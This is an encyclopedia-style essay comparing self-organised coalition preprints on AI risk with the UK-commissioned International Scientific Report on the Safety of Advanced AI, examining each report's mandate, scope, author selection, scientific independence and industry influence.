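# Government-commissioned AI safety reports compared with volunteer coalition preprints

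## Two kinds of many-author report on AI risk

In many-author reports on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), specialists from computer science, security, economics, law and other fields describe what could go wrong and, usually, what to do about it. From 2018 to 2023 the best known came from researchers who organised themselves. They met at a workshop or passed round a draft, collected co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, and posted the result online. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), which the UK government published in May 2024, was a different kind of report. Governments had agreed at a summit to support it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, and 30 countries, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations (UN) nominated a panel to advise him.

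A *coalition preprint* is a many-author report whose writers organised themselves and posted it online, usually on arXiv, without prior journal review. A *commissioned report* is one that a government or international body asked for, under published rules on who writes it, who advises and what it may contain.

A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before any journal has accepted it. arXiv is a free online archive for such papers, whose moderators check that a submission is on topic and scholarly in form, but not whether its claims are right. In peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to independent specialists, who advise on whether to publish it and what to change. The interim report also appeared outside a journal, under Crown copyright in the research series of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so lack of journal publication does not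 by itself distinguish the two kinds of report.

The two kinds of report differ in who asked for them, who wrote them, who could change the text, what the writers are not allowed to say, and what authority they claim for their work. The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others, so the labels "independent" and "official" are less informative than they seem. A self-organised group can submit its draft to hard outside criticism, and a government can pay for a report while leaving the wording to scientists.

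### Five coalition preprints

The earliest of the five papers compared with the interim report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence organised the workshop. On the second day a smaller group agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The paper, which has 26 authors, argued that AI would let more people mount attacks, make new kinds of attack possible, and make attacks more effective and harder to trace. It covered only deliberate misuse, and only technology already available or plausible within five years. One of its four recommendations asked policymakers to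 work closely with technical researchers, and another asked AI researchers to let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) repeated the method on a larger scale in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. A workshop in San Francisco in April 2019 led to a report with 59 authors from 30 institutions. The five lead writers worked at OpenAI, at the two Cambridge centres that had helped to organise the Oxford workshop, and at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The group complained that AI companies had adopted ethics principles that bound nobody and that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make "verifiable claims" instead, meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. Their ten recommendations for making this possible included third-party audits, bounties for people who find bias or safety flaws, and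 public funding of computing power for academics.

The other three papers appeared between May and October 2023, when ChatGPT had already drawn wide public interest to AI. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers must test separately whether a model has capabilities that could cause extreme harm and whether it has a propensity to use them harmfully. By "extreme" they meant, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they held that sufficiently worrying results should delay or pause a training run. The paper had 21 authors from 12 institutions. Ten of them, including the lead author, Toby Shevlane, worked at Google DeepMind, and others worked at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic.

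In July Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, turned from testing to law. They defined "frontier AI" as highly capable models, adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Self-regulation by the industry would probably not suffice, they argued, and governments needed three building blocks:

- a process for setting safety standards;
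- registration and reporting duties, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- a means of securing compliance, which might go as far as licences.

The 24 authors listed 22 institutions in total. The six who convened and steered the work came from institutions including the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff of two companies that such rules would cover therefore helped set the paper's direction.

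*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in October, is the last, shortest and most urgent of the five. All 24 authors, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, gave a university or research institute as their affiliation, and the title page lists no convening institution. They warned that society might irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. They called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also called on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared.

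All five groups made recommendations, but being listed as an author did not mean the same thing each time. Bengio and colleagues called theirs a "consensus paper". Anderljung and colleagues noted that, given the size of the group, authorship did not imply that either the individual or their employer endorsed every claim. The 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues carried a similar note, which applied to everyone except its five lead authors. Its 59 names therefore show how many people contributed, but not how many agreed with all ten recommendations.

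The five papers had overlapping author lists. Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk was an author of four, and Bengio of three. Governments chose Bengio to chair a report of their own after he had co-authored coalition preprints in 2020, May 2023 and October 2023.

### From Bletchley Park to the interim report

The first international AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, shortly after the last of the five preprints came out. It brought together government representatives and leaders from academia, business and civil society. The participating countries, the EU and the UN promised to support an internationally authored scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. In the UK government's May 2024 press release *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's science secretary, said she had commissioned Bengio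 to produce it. The project was first called the "State of Science" report.

On 1 February 2024 the UK government published the principles and procedures for the work. The interim report followed on 17 May 2024, about six months after it was commissioned. Bengio (2024) writes in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that it was delivered to the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May. The full version, planned in time for the next summit, in France, appeared in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Further editions came later, and the UN set up its own scientific panel.

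Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim report, by its own count. Bengio, as Chair, held ultimate responsibility for the text. He oversaw 26 senior advisers and a writing group of 16 researchers, with Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center as lead writer. The countries, the EU and the UN had nominated the 32 members of the Expert Advisory Panel. A Secretariat of UK government staff, hosted by the country's AI Safety Institute, ran the process.

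Bengio says the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) inspired this structure. The IPCC is a UN body founded in 1988. It does no research of its own. Scientists from many countries assess published climate research for it, and delegates of its member governments approve the summary of each report line by line.

### What the interim report contains

The report covers only general-purpose AI, which it defines as AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. It concentrates on systems at least as capable as the best of early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra. Citing the short time available, it leaves out "narrow" AI, built for one task or a few similar ones, although such AI can do serious harm in hiring, medicine or driving. It leaves autonomous weapons to other forums. The report mentions the benefits of AI but does not try to assess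 them comprehensively.

The interim report draws on existing research, and the field moves too fast for all of it to have been peer-reviewed. Instead of requiring peer review, the report lists the marks of a good source. Such a source makes an original contribution, engages with earlier literature, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods and their limits, and has influenced other scientists. Like the coalition preprints, some of the commissioned report's sources are unrefereed, so readers depend on its writers to have selected them well.

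The first of the report's four main chapters covered capabilities. It attributed recent progress mostly to developers' use of ever more resources. Each year, the computing power used to train the leading models had been growing about fourfold and the volume of training data about two and a half times, while algorithms became 1.5 to 3 times more efficient. The report projected that if these trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the most compute-intensive models published in 2023. Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would keep pace. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The report presented both views without choosing between them.

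The chapter on assessment methods covers case studies, benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and audits. All of these are spot checks, and none gives a quantitative guarantee of safety, because a system that behaves well on the inputs testers try may behave differently with other users or after small modifications. Companies also often withhold the access and information that outside auditors need for a rigorous audit.

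In the longest of the four chapters the writers sorted risks into three classes.

| Class of risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation; cyber offence; misuse of science, for instance to make biological weapons |
| Malfunctions | Products that do not work as users expect; bias; loss of human control over AI systems |
| Systemic risks | Labour market disruption; a global divide in AI development; market concentration; environmental damage; loss of privacy; copyright infringement |

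The interim report's headings cover a wider range of risks than any one of the five preprints. Brundage and colleagues in 2018 dealt only with malicious use and expressly excluded dangers such as mass unemployment, and Shevlane and colleagues looked only at harms of extreme scale. The interim report covers both catastrophic and everyday risks and grades the evidence for each. In May 2024 it described scams and fake sexual images as relatively well documented, found no strong evidence that current systems helped anyone make biological weapons, and reported a broad consensus that existing systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. It recorded disagreement about how plausible a future loss of control might be. It also identified conditions that make several risks worse at once, including developers' poor understanding of how their own models work and the competitive pressure to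 release products quickly.

The last of the four chapters surveys technical mitigation. Developers can train a model on inputs designed to make it fail, remove hazardous capabilities, monitor a system once it is in use, or reduce the personal data in its training set. The writers concluded that every known technique had limits and that none gave strong assurance against harm. An adversary could usually get around safeguards against misuse with low to moderate effort. The chapter omits the licences, reporting duties and spending targets discussed in the preprints from July and October 2023, because the interim report leaves the choice of policy to policymakers.

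## Mandate: who asked for the report

The UK government ruled out policy recommendations on the day it announced the report. This restriction was part of the report's mandate. A mandate is a request from a body entitled to make it, with a stated task and limits. It determines whom the writers work for and which decisions about subject and date they cannot make, but it does not make their findings more accurate. Volunteer coalitions set their own task, so they have a mandate only in a loose sense. The interim report had a mandate in the full sense, but from the UK rather than from all the countries that backed the project.

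### From the Declaration to the rulebook

The first document in the chain is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which 28 countries and the EU agreed to on 1 November. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". They did not mention a report or assign anyone to write one.

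The report first appears in a statement that the UK issued the next day as chair of the summit. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the countries at Bletchley Park had "agreed to support the development" of an independent report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK, as host, had commissioned Bengio to chair it and would provide the Secretariat. The government presented the project as part of the commitment in the Declaration, which is fair as to the general aim, though the countries had left open how they would pursue it.

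A second account, the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), came out on the same day. It describes the report as "the UK's initiative", which all the countries attending welcomed. Digital ministers also committed to working together on it, and hoped it would give countries outside the summit a shared basis of understanding too. The UK had already published its own discussion paper on frontier AI on 25 October, a week before the summit. Nominees from other countries advised on the new report, which probably gave it a better chance of persuading governments that would have treated a British paper as a British view.

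The UK government published the rules three months later, on 1 February 2024, in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, subtitled "principles and procedures". The document turned a summit announcement into a mandate with definite terms. In its press release of the same day, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, the government announced the project's new name and the members of the Expert Advisory Panel.

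### What the mandate fixed

The UK had announced in its November statement that the report would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, identify priorities for further research, and make no policy or regulatory recommendations. The rulebook kept the focus on existing research and the ban on recommendations, but replaced the single report promised for the next summit with two publications, due in the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The first appeared on time, and the second was delayed until January 2025.

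Because they were restricted to existing research, the writers could not run their own tests or surveys when the literature was thin. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, for example, found no strong evidence that current systems helped anyone make biological weapons, but it had only a few studies to draw on, and researchers had scarcely assessed future large-scale threats. A reader who is reassured by this finding is therefore relying partly on the absence of research. A coalition with time and laboratory access could have tried to produce the missing evidence, although none of the five preprints attempted this.

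Within these limits, the rules gave the Chair final authority over the report's scope, the writing group's membership, and the content, including the final wording. He also appointed the senior advisers and decided matters on which the panel could not agree. The UK's summary of the summit had described a smaller job for Bengio, chairing "the Report's writing group". By February he had ultimate responsibility for the report from beginning to end.

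Besides arranging meetings, the Secretariat managed the recruitment of writers and advised the Chair on whom to choose. It worked with governments to form the panel, collated the panel's comments and coordinated the edits that followed. It was also to advise the Chair on how to make the report suitable for policymakers. The Secretariat took part in every stage at which the text could change, though the UK government did not give it the final say on any of these matters.

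### From frontier AI to general-purpose AI

Bengio used his authority over the report's scope. The UK had asked for a report on "frontier AI", and his group delivered one on general-purpose AI.

People used "frontier AI" in two senses in 2023. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguish a frontier that moves as the field advances from one defined by how much risk a model poses. The countries at the Bletchley Park summit used the first sense, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models of the day, together with some narrow systems that could cause harm. Four months before the summit, Anderljung and colleagues had defined the frontier by risk. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other legislation already used it differently.

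In its rulebook, the UK government refers to "advanced AI systems", not "frontier AI" or "general-purpose AI". It asks for comprehensive coverage of whichever systems "are determined to be in scope", which left the choice to the Chair, Yoshua Bengio. On the day the rulebook was published, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, was still promising research on "frontier AI development". By May the report's subject was general-purpose AI. Bengio did not decide this alone, since his foreword thanks the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope". But the panel could only advise, and no government had to approve the result.

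The range of models covered changed less than the new label suggests. The writers concentrated on systems at least as capable as the best of early 2024, which is close to what the countries at the summit had meant by the frontier. They left out dangerous narrow systems, which the Declaration had included, except for some evidence about them used in passing. They also added models that perform many tasks within one science, including AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules.

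The range of risks changed more. In November the UK government had spoken of a "narrowly defined scope", and in the Declaration the countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The interim report goes beyond catastrophic dangers and also covers job losses, carbon emissions and copyright. Bengio could cite the Declaration's opening paragraphs in support, which mention bias, privacy and the protection of human rights.

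In a closing note to the interim report, Bengio wrote that he was confident it had been right to cover only general-purpose AI. He conceded that AI systems vary so much that it is hard to separate any group of them cleanly, and he left the scope of the next report open. As Chair, he could choose the subject, but the summit calendar limited his choice, and the writers left out narrow AI because they lacked time.

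### Whether the nations mandated the report

Describing the interim report as "mandated by the nations" would be too strong, because no treaty provided for it and the countries at Bletchley Park did not vote on it. A summit is a meeting, not an organisation, so no standing body of members could instruct a chair, approve a budget or receive the finished text. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed, has a much better claim to a mandate from nations.

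The evidence for what the other countries agreed to is also one-sided. They all signed the Declaration, which does not mention the report. The claims that they "agreed to support" the report and "welcomed" it come from two texts that the UK wrote as chair of the summit. There is no reason to think the UK misreported their positions, and a government that objected could have said so. But agreeing to support a project that somebody else had already commissioned was a modest commitment, since it did not oblige any country to contribute money, accept the findings or act on them.

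The list of supporting countries changed between documents. The Declaration names 28 countries, and the UK government's statement a day later listed those 28 and Mexico. Thirty countries, these 29 and New Zealand, nominated members of the panel. New Zealand joined the commitment to the Declaration only in October 2024, five months after the interim report came out. Mexico and New Zealand helped to advise on the report without having agreed to the text on which the UK based it.

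Other governments also contributed to the report. Each of the 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated a panel member, and these nominees commented on the scope and on a full draft. The governments of China and the United States both took part. Neither a British discussion paper nor any of the coalition preprints had involved both governments. The report can accurately be described as "commissioned by the UK with the support of 30 countries, the EU and the UN". The interim report's disclaimer similarly refers to "the governments that have supported its development" and adds that the report does not represent their views.

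The UK did most of the practical work. Its AI Safety Institute hosted the Secretariat, and its science department published the report. Benjamin Prud'homme of Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, is also listed as a Secretariat member, so the staff were not all British officials. By providing the Secretariat, the UK bore at least the cost of running the process. The government did not set a budget or ask other countries to contribute to one in either its November statement or the rulebook.

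The UK also owned the text. Under the rulebook, the first two publications were Crown copyright, which the British state holds in official works. If the 30 countries had commissioned the report jointly, they would have needed an arrangement to share the rights or a common organisation to hold them. Crown copyright made little difference to most readers, because the government released the interim report under its Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy and adapt a work if they acknowledge the source.

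### How far the scientists were independent

In his foreword to the interim report, Bengio writes that the UK government's agreement to "complete independence" for the scientists was important to him. According to the executive summary, the writers, led by the Chair, collectively had "full discretion" over the report's content. Yet when the UK government announced the panel in February, Bengio had said that the countries behind the Declaration would "all have a hand in" writing the report.

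The two remarks are compatible if "a hand" means advice. Under the rules, the panel gave feedback and the Chair decided what to do with it. Panel members who still disagreed could have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix, but neither UK officials nor foreign nominees could change the main text against the Chair's will. Such strong protection for the wording is unusual in a report on which so many governments advised. IPCC scientists, by comparison, need government delegates to approve each line of their summaries.

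Independence is less well protected in other respects. The word "independence" does not appear in the rulebook, so the promise of complete independence rests on the Chair's powers and on the agreement Bengio has reported. The UK government did not specify how it would choose a Chair, how long a Chair would serve or on what grounds it might replace one. It promised an open process, but "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues". It also said that the rules should be reviewed before any further reports, but not who would have to agree to changes. A Chair who expected to continue would have reason to stay on good terms with the government that appointed him, whatever his formal powers.

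The Secretariat could also have influenced the text without deciding anything, because its officials suggested writers, collated comments and advised on presentation. They worked for a government with its own AI policies, and their host, the AI Safety Institute, had a professional interest in one of the report's subjects because its job was to test advanced models. The Secretariat also thanks the institute for comments and feedback. If the institute had softened the text anywhere, the chapter on testing would be a likely place. In that chapter, however, the writers concluded that existing tests are spot checks that cannot guarantee safety, which is an unflattering assessment of the institute's main activity. This doesn't rule out influence elsewhere, but it counts against the suspicion that the Secretariat steered the conclusions to suit its employer.

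The scientists were free to say what the evidence showed, and the Chair could decide which evidence was relevant. But "complete" still overstates their freedom, because the UK government had decided before they began that they would not produce new evidence or recommend laws, and had set the publication date.

### How two coalitions gave themselves a task

The volunteer coalitions set the mandates for their own preprints. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) began with a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. According to the Centre, they invited specialists in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets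 people use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. They spent the first day on presentations and on possible attacks and defences.

The organisers planned to turn the results into a research agenda over the following months. A year after the workshop, they published a much larger document. Jessica Cussins, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, described a 100-page report by authors from 14 institutions (Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*). It contained a research agenda and recommendations for policymakers. Brundage, Avin and their co-authors had drafted it from notes of the discussions and their own research, then circulated the draft to everyone who had attended and to other specialists. No government had set a deadline or defined the task, so they were free to take longer and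 to add recommendations.

Brundage and colleagues were also free to choose their subject. They left out system-level dangers such as a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers, although they called these threats "real, important, and urgent". Focusing on deliberate attacks was sensible, and they explained the choice. But they answered to nobody who could have told them that policymakers also needed an account of the system-level dangers.

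Self-organised groups still need money and a place to meet. The Future of Humanity Institute hosted the workshop, and the paper by Brundage and colleagues acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute without describing its terms. The University of Cambridge's repository entry for the paper also lists the February Foundation, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the Templeton World Charity Foundation as sponsors. At least some of the money therefore came from private philanthropy, and one of the funders had a public position on AI risk. This is not evidence that funders influenced the conclusions, but a sceptical reader can ask whether they did, just as they can ask whether a government influenced a report produced with its Secretariat. This paper had no published rules on who had the final say.

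*Frontier AI Regulation* had no comparable founding event. According to a note on its title page, three people did much of the writing and research, helped to convene the group and set the paper's direction: Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. Three more edited the paper, convened the group and helped to set the direction: Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind, Anton Korinek of the Brookings Institution and the University of Virginia, and Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Other authors contributed research or comments, or took part in a workshop on a draft.

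The acknowledgements in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues list 35 people who gave feedback but no funder. The contributors' employers presumably paid for the paper by letting staff spend time on it. OpenAI posted it on its website. Two of the three people who did most to shape this proposal for regulating frontier developers worked for one of those developers. Company staff may know better than outsiders which rules would be workable, and these authors argued for government enforcement against their own industry. But they also chose the question the paper would answer, and with it the kind of model the new rules would cover.

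*Frontier AI Regulation* was written by people who knew that nobody had appointed them to make law. They admitted that their definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for use in regulation, and wrote that it was "not our role" to determine exactly what should fall within the scope of their proposals, which would take analysis and input from a wider range of people. They had chosen their own mandate, so they could set its limits wherever they liked and say as much about licensing as they thought useful.

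The freedom to choose when to publish mattered as much as the freedom to choose the subject. The paper appeared in July 2023, when governments were still working out what to do about models like those behind ChatGPT, and it could offer them a detailed regulatory scheme. Bengio's writers had to publish in time for particular summits, whether or not the evidence was ready, and could not offer a scheme. In return, they had an audience, since the UK had announced that their report would inform discussions at the next summits. No government had committed to reading the coalition papers. The UK government also instructed the Secretariat to explore ways of continuing the reports after 2024, whereas no one outside the coalitions had a duty to keep their papers up to date.

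## Author selection: nominated, appointed or invited

A coalition that sets its own task also chooses its own members. The six people who convened *Frontier AI Regulation* could invite anyone they thought useful and did not have to explain why they left others out. For the interim report, governments nominated the Expert Advisory Panel, while Bengio, as Chair, appointed the writing group and the senior advisers. Nomination tends to make a group representative, appointment tends to bring in experts, and invitation favours people who already know the organisers and broadly agree with them.

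### How governments chose the panel

In the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Rishi Sunak recalled proposing "a truly global expert panel to publish a State of AI Science report" and announced that every country had committed to nominate experts. The nominees were at first supposed to do more than advise, but the rules that the UK government published three months later limited them to advising.

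Those rules let the nations choose the panel members. They set no test of scientific qualification and gave the Chair no authority over who joined. A nominee could tell the writers what looked wrong or missing from their country's point of view, and could share the findings at home. Under the UK's July 2025 notice on the panel for the *International AI Safety Report*, members were to promote the findings in their own countries. Some governments nominated prominent scientists, though the rules did not require it. Germany's nominee, Antonio Krüger, runs the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and China's, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

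The right to nominate came from the summit's guest list, which official texts describe in two ways. The rulebook refers to nations "present" at Bletchley Park, while the UK government press release of the same day refers to nations "invited" there. The difference matters for New Zealand, which nominated Gill Jolly without having agreed to the Declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit opened, includes New Zealand but omits Chile and Mexico. Adding those two countries and the UK, as host, to the 27 governments on the list gives the 30 countries on the panel, so "invited" describes the membership better than "present". On either reading, countries qualified through diplomacy, and a country with strong AI researchers but no invitation had no nominee of its own.

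A government can also stop nominating panel members. The US Department of Commerce supplied a member for the interim report and the January 2025 edition, and the UK's July 2025 notice still listed one, a deputy general counsel at the department. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 nominating nations instead of 30, and the United States is the one missing from the contributor list. The departure weakened the panel's claim to represent the leading AI nations. The report kept its American expertise because researchers at Stanford, MIT and other American universities owed their places to the Chair and continued to write and advise.

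### How the Chair chose the writers

Under the rules, Bengio was to choose writers with a range of backgrounds and expertise, and the process was to include experts with a breadth of views. He did not have to invite applications or publish his reasons for choosing each person. He therefore decided who was expert enough, with advice from the Secretariat, and outsiders can assess his judgement only from the names of the people he chose.

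The chair seems to have taken the instruction about breadth seriously. The senior advisers to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* included both Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has long warned that people could lose control of advanced AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about the technology. The economist Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund and the former European politician Marietje Schaake brought knowledge that computer scientists usually lack.

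The writing group was less geographically varied. Eight of its 16 members worked at universities, six of them American, and the other eight at research institutes, think tanks and similar organisations. Fourteen listed affiliations in North America or Europe. The other two were Leila Khalatbari in Hong Kong and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. No member listed an affiliation in Africa or Latin America, but the senior advisers included people from Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, and the panel had members from Kenya, Rwanda and Mexico, so people from these regions could comment on a text that researchers elsewhere had drafted.

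Personal acquaintance also played some part in appointments. Danielle Goldfarb, one of the writers, and Sören Mindermann, who coordinated the scientific work, both came from Mila, Bengio's institute. A chair in a hurry will turn to people whose work he knows, so appointment and invitation differ less in practice than on paper. The rulebook did, however, give critics a stated standard for judging the choices.

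### How coalitions found their authors

The organisers of the two preprints that appeared in May and July 2023 drew on a small circle. Seven people co-wrote both: Markus Anderljung, Shahar Avin, Lewis Ho, Noam Kolt, Jade Leung, Divya Siddarth and Jess Whittlestone. Anderljung and colleagues also thanked four more of the May paper's authors, including Shevlane, for comments. Eleven of the 21 people who wrote about model evaluation in May had thus co-written or commented on the July proposal for regulation. Almost all the institutions on the two title pages are British, American or Canadian.

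People who have worked together share a vocabulary, trust one another with rough drafts and can finish while a question is still open, but they may stop noticing the assumptions they share. *Frontier AI Regulation* did not require its authors to endorse every claim, but somebody who thought that frontier AI needed no special regulation had little reason to spend weeks helping to design it. Readers cannot tell from the author list how many people declined to take part, or whom the organisers never asked.

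### Seventy-five experts or 76

The interim report states a total of 75 experts but lists 76 contributors, and it does not explain the difference. The January 2025 edition states a total of 96, which matches its list when counted the same way.

| Contributors | Interim, May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scientific coordinator or lead | 1 | 1 | none |
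| Writers, including lead writers | 16 | 29 | 33 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 | 24 |
| Advisers to the Chair | none | none | 2 |
| Expert Advisory Panel | 32 | 33 | 32 |
| Total from the names | 76 | 96 | 92 |
| Total as stated | 75 | 96 | over 100 |

The figures exclude the Secretariat and outside reviewers. The names for 2026 come from the author list on arXiv. The "over 100" experts of that edition must therefore include some non-authors, perhaps some of the many reviewers thanked by name.

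The arXiv version of *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists 44 authors. They are the Chair, the coordinator, the 16 writers and the 26 senior advisers, and a name-by-name check found no panel members among them. This matches the rulebook, in which the UK government promised "shared credit as contributors" to the writers and senior advisers but did not mention credit for the panel. Everyone listed as an author on arXiv had either led the report or worked on it at the Chair's request, while the government nominees appeared only in the report's list of contributors.

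The 2026 edition has a more inclusive author list. Of its 92 names, 32 are panel members, listed alphabetically after the senior advisers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain at the front of the report that the panel still "provided technical feedback only". The abstract on arXiv is less clear, because it mentions more than 100 contributing experts and then states that "these independent experts" had full discretion over the content. Read literally, that would include the panel, but in the report itself only the writing team under the Chair has that discretion. The longer author list therefore shares credit more widely but does not show that governments' nominees had become co-writers.

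Coalitions granted authorship freely from the start. Anderljung and colleagues could list someone as an author for giving detailed feedback on a draft. The interim report's panel members were due to meet at least twice and comment on drafts, so most of them would probably have qualified as authors under that rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists 24 authors and the interim report lists 44 on arXiv, but comparing these numbers is misleading because the two groups had met different requirements. Neither number shows how many people wrote the text.

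### Officials, an executive and two advisers who left

Governments often nominated their own staff. Based on the affiliations in the interim report, about 15 of the 32 panel members then worked for a ministry, a government agency or office, the European Commission or the UN. They included the UK's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, the US Department of Commerce's Saif M. Khan, and an official from the office of the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. Including public research bodies and funders, such as Australia's CSIRO and Science Foundation Ireland, would raise the count.

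Scholars are also hard to separate from officials. Italy's nominee, Andrea Monti, was listed in May 2024 under the University of Chieti-Pescara, but the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists him as a legal expert for an undersecretary of state.

Officials were useful because they knew which questions ministers ask and could take the findings to the departments that would use them. But when a serving official comments on a draft, readers of the finished report cannot tell whether the comment was a personal scientific opinion or an employer's position. The interim report's disclaimer about governments' views does not clarify the capacity in which a nominee gave advice. The writers use the phrase "expert representatives" in their conclusion, which combines two roles that can conflict.

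Japan raised a different problem by nominating Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, to the interim report's advisory panel. Bengio had kept private-sector representatives out of the report to avoid conflicts of interest, but this exclusion covered only the people he chose, and as Chair he had no power to refuse a government's nominee. Sony had sent a delegation to the summit, although it was not one of the companies whose chatbots had prompted the event. As an owner of music and film rights, it also had a stake in at least one of the report's subjects, copyright. There is no sign that Kitano used his seat to protect Sony, and he was one of 32 advisers. Because the 2026 author list on arXiv includes the panel, Kitano is now also a named author of an edition of the report.

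Two senior advisers changed jobs before the interim report came out. Pascale Fung of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology went to Meta, which develops AI models, and Paul Christiano went to the US AI Safety Institute. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes beside each name that the person contributed before taking up the new role. This follows the rulebook's requirement for transparency about contributors' interests and presents Fung's advice as an academic's. The notes give no dates, so readers cannot tell how long before each move the advice ended, or whether either adviser was already discussing the new job. Christiano's move raises less concern about a conflict of interest because his new employer was a public body with no product to sell.

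The list of contributors otherwise gives only current affiliations. It omits shareholdings, consultancies, company research grants and previous employers. Readers cannot use it to tell an academic with company funding from one without, which limits how much protection a rule based on employment can provide.

### Companies shut out, then asked to comment

In his closing note to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio writes that he and his colleagues "intentionally excluded" input from private sector representatives. They did so because governments might use the report to decide how to regulate AI developers, who would have gained from a text that played down the risks or made their own safety methods look adequate. Bengio's team took advice only from the writers, the senior advisers and specialists needed for particular sections, including a very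 small number of civil society organisations. The Secretariat thanked four British ones: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

Bengio openly acknowledged that the choice of writers had drawbacks. He wrote that companies had driven most of the recent advances in capabilities and also did research on how to assess and reduce risks. He added that civil society organisations had been crucial to the field's understanding of those risks. His writers could read what companies had published, but they had no company staff to tell them what a technical paper had left out or what had failed in practice. He called for evidence from both companies and civil society for the next edition, and gave an email address for submissions.

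Companies influenced the interim report through its sources. Ten of its first 12 references carry an asterisk, which marks a publication by an AI company or a preprint with at least half its authors at one. Most of those ten describe particular models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the proportion is not typical of the evidence on risks. The asterisk is a helpful but incomplete warning because it does not cover work by company researchers in journals or conference proceedings. For example, the paper by Google researchers that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, has no asterisk.

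Companies contributed to the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* as reviewers. The report lists 14 from industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, and 19 from civil society. Bengio thanked them for feedback that had made the text more comprehensive. OpenAI was not a reviewer, although Bengio considered early results from its o3 model important enough to add a special note before publication.

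AI Forum New Zealand, a membership body that reviewed the draft, says it was one of only 80 organisations worldwide invited to do so. If so, fewer than half of those invited appear among the 33 named reviewers. Because the draft was confidential, the forum gave the job to a small sub-committee of its executive council. The sub-committee drew attention to biased algorithms and to data sets that under-represent Māori and other indigenous peoples, and asked for more on data governance and on the combination of AI with robotics. A wider consultation can find gaps like these. But the report lists the forum under civil society, although the sub-committee included staff of Spark, a telecommunications company, and of the engineering firm Mott MacDonald, so the report's headings do not fully separate industry interests from those of civil society.

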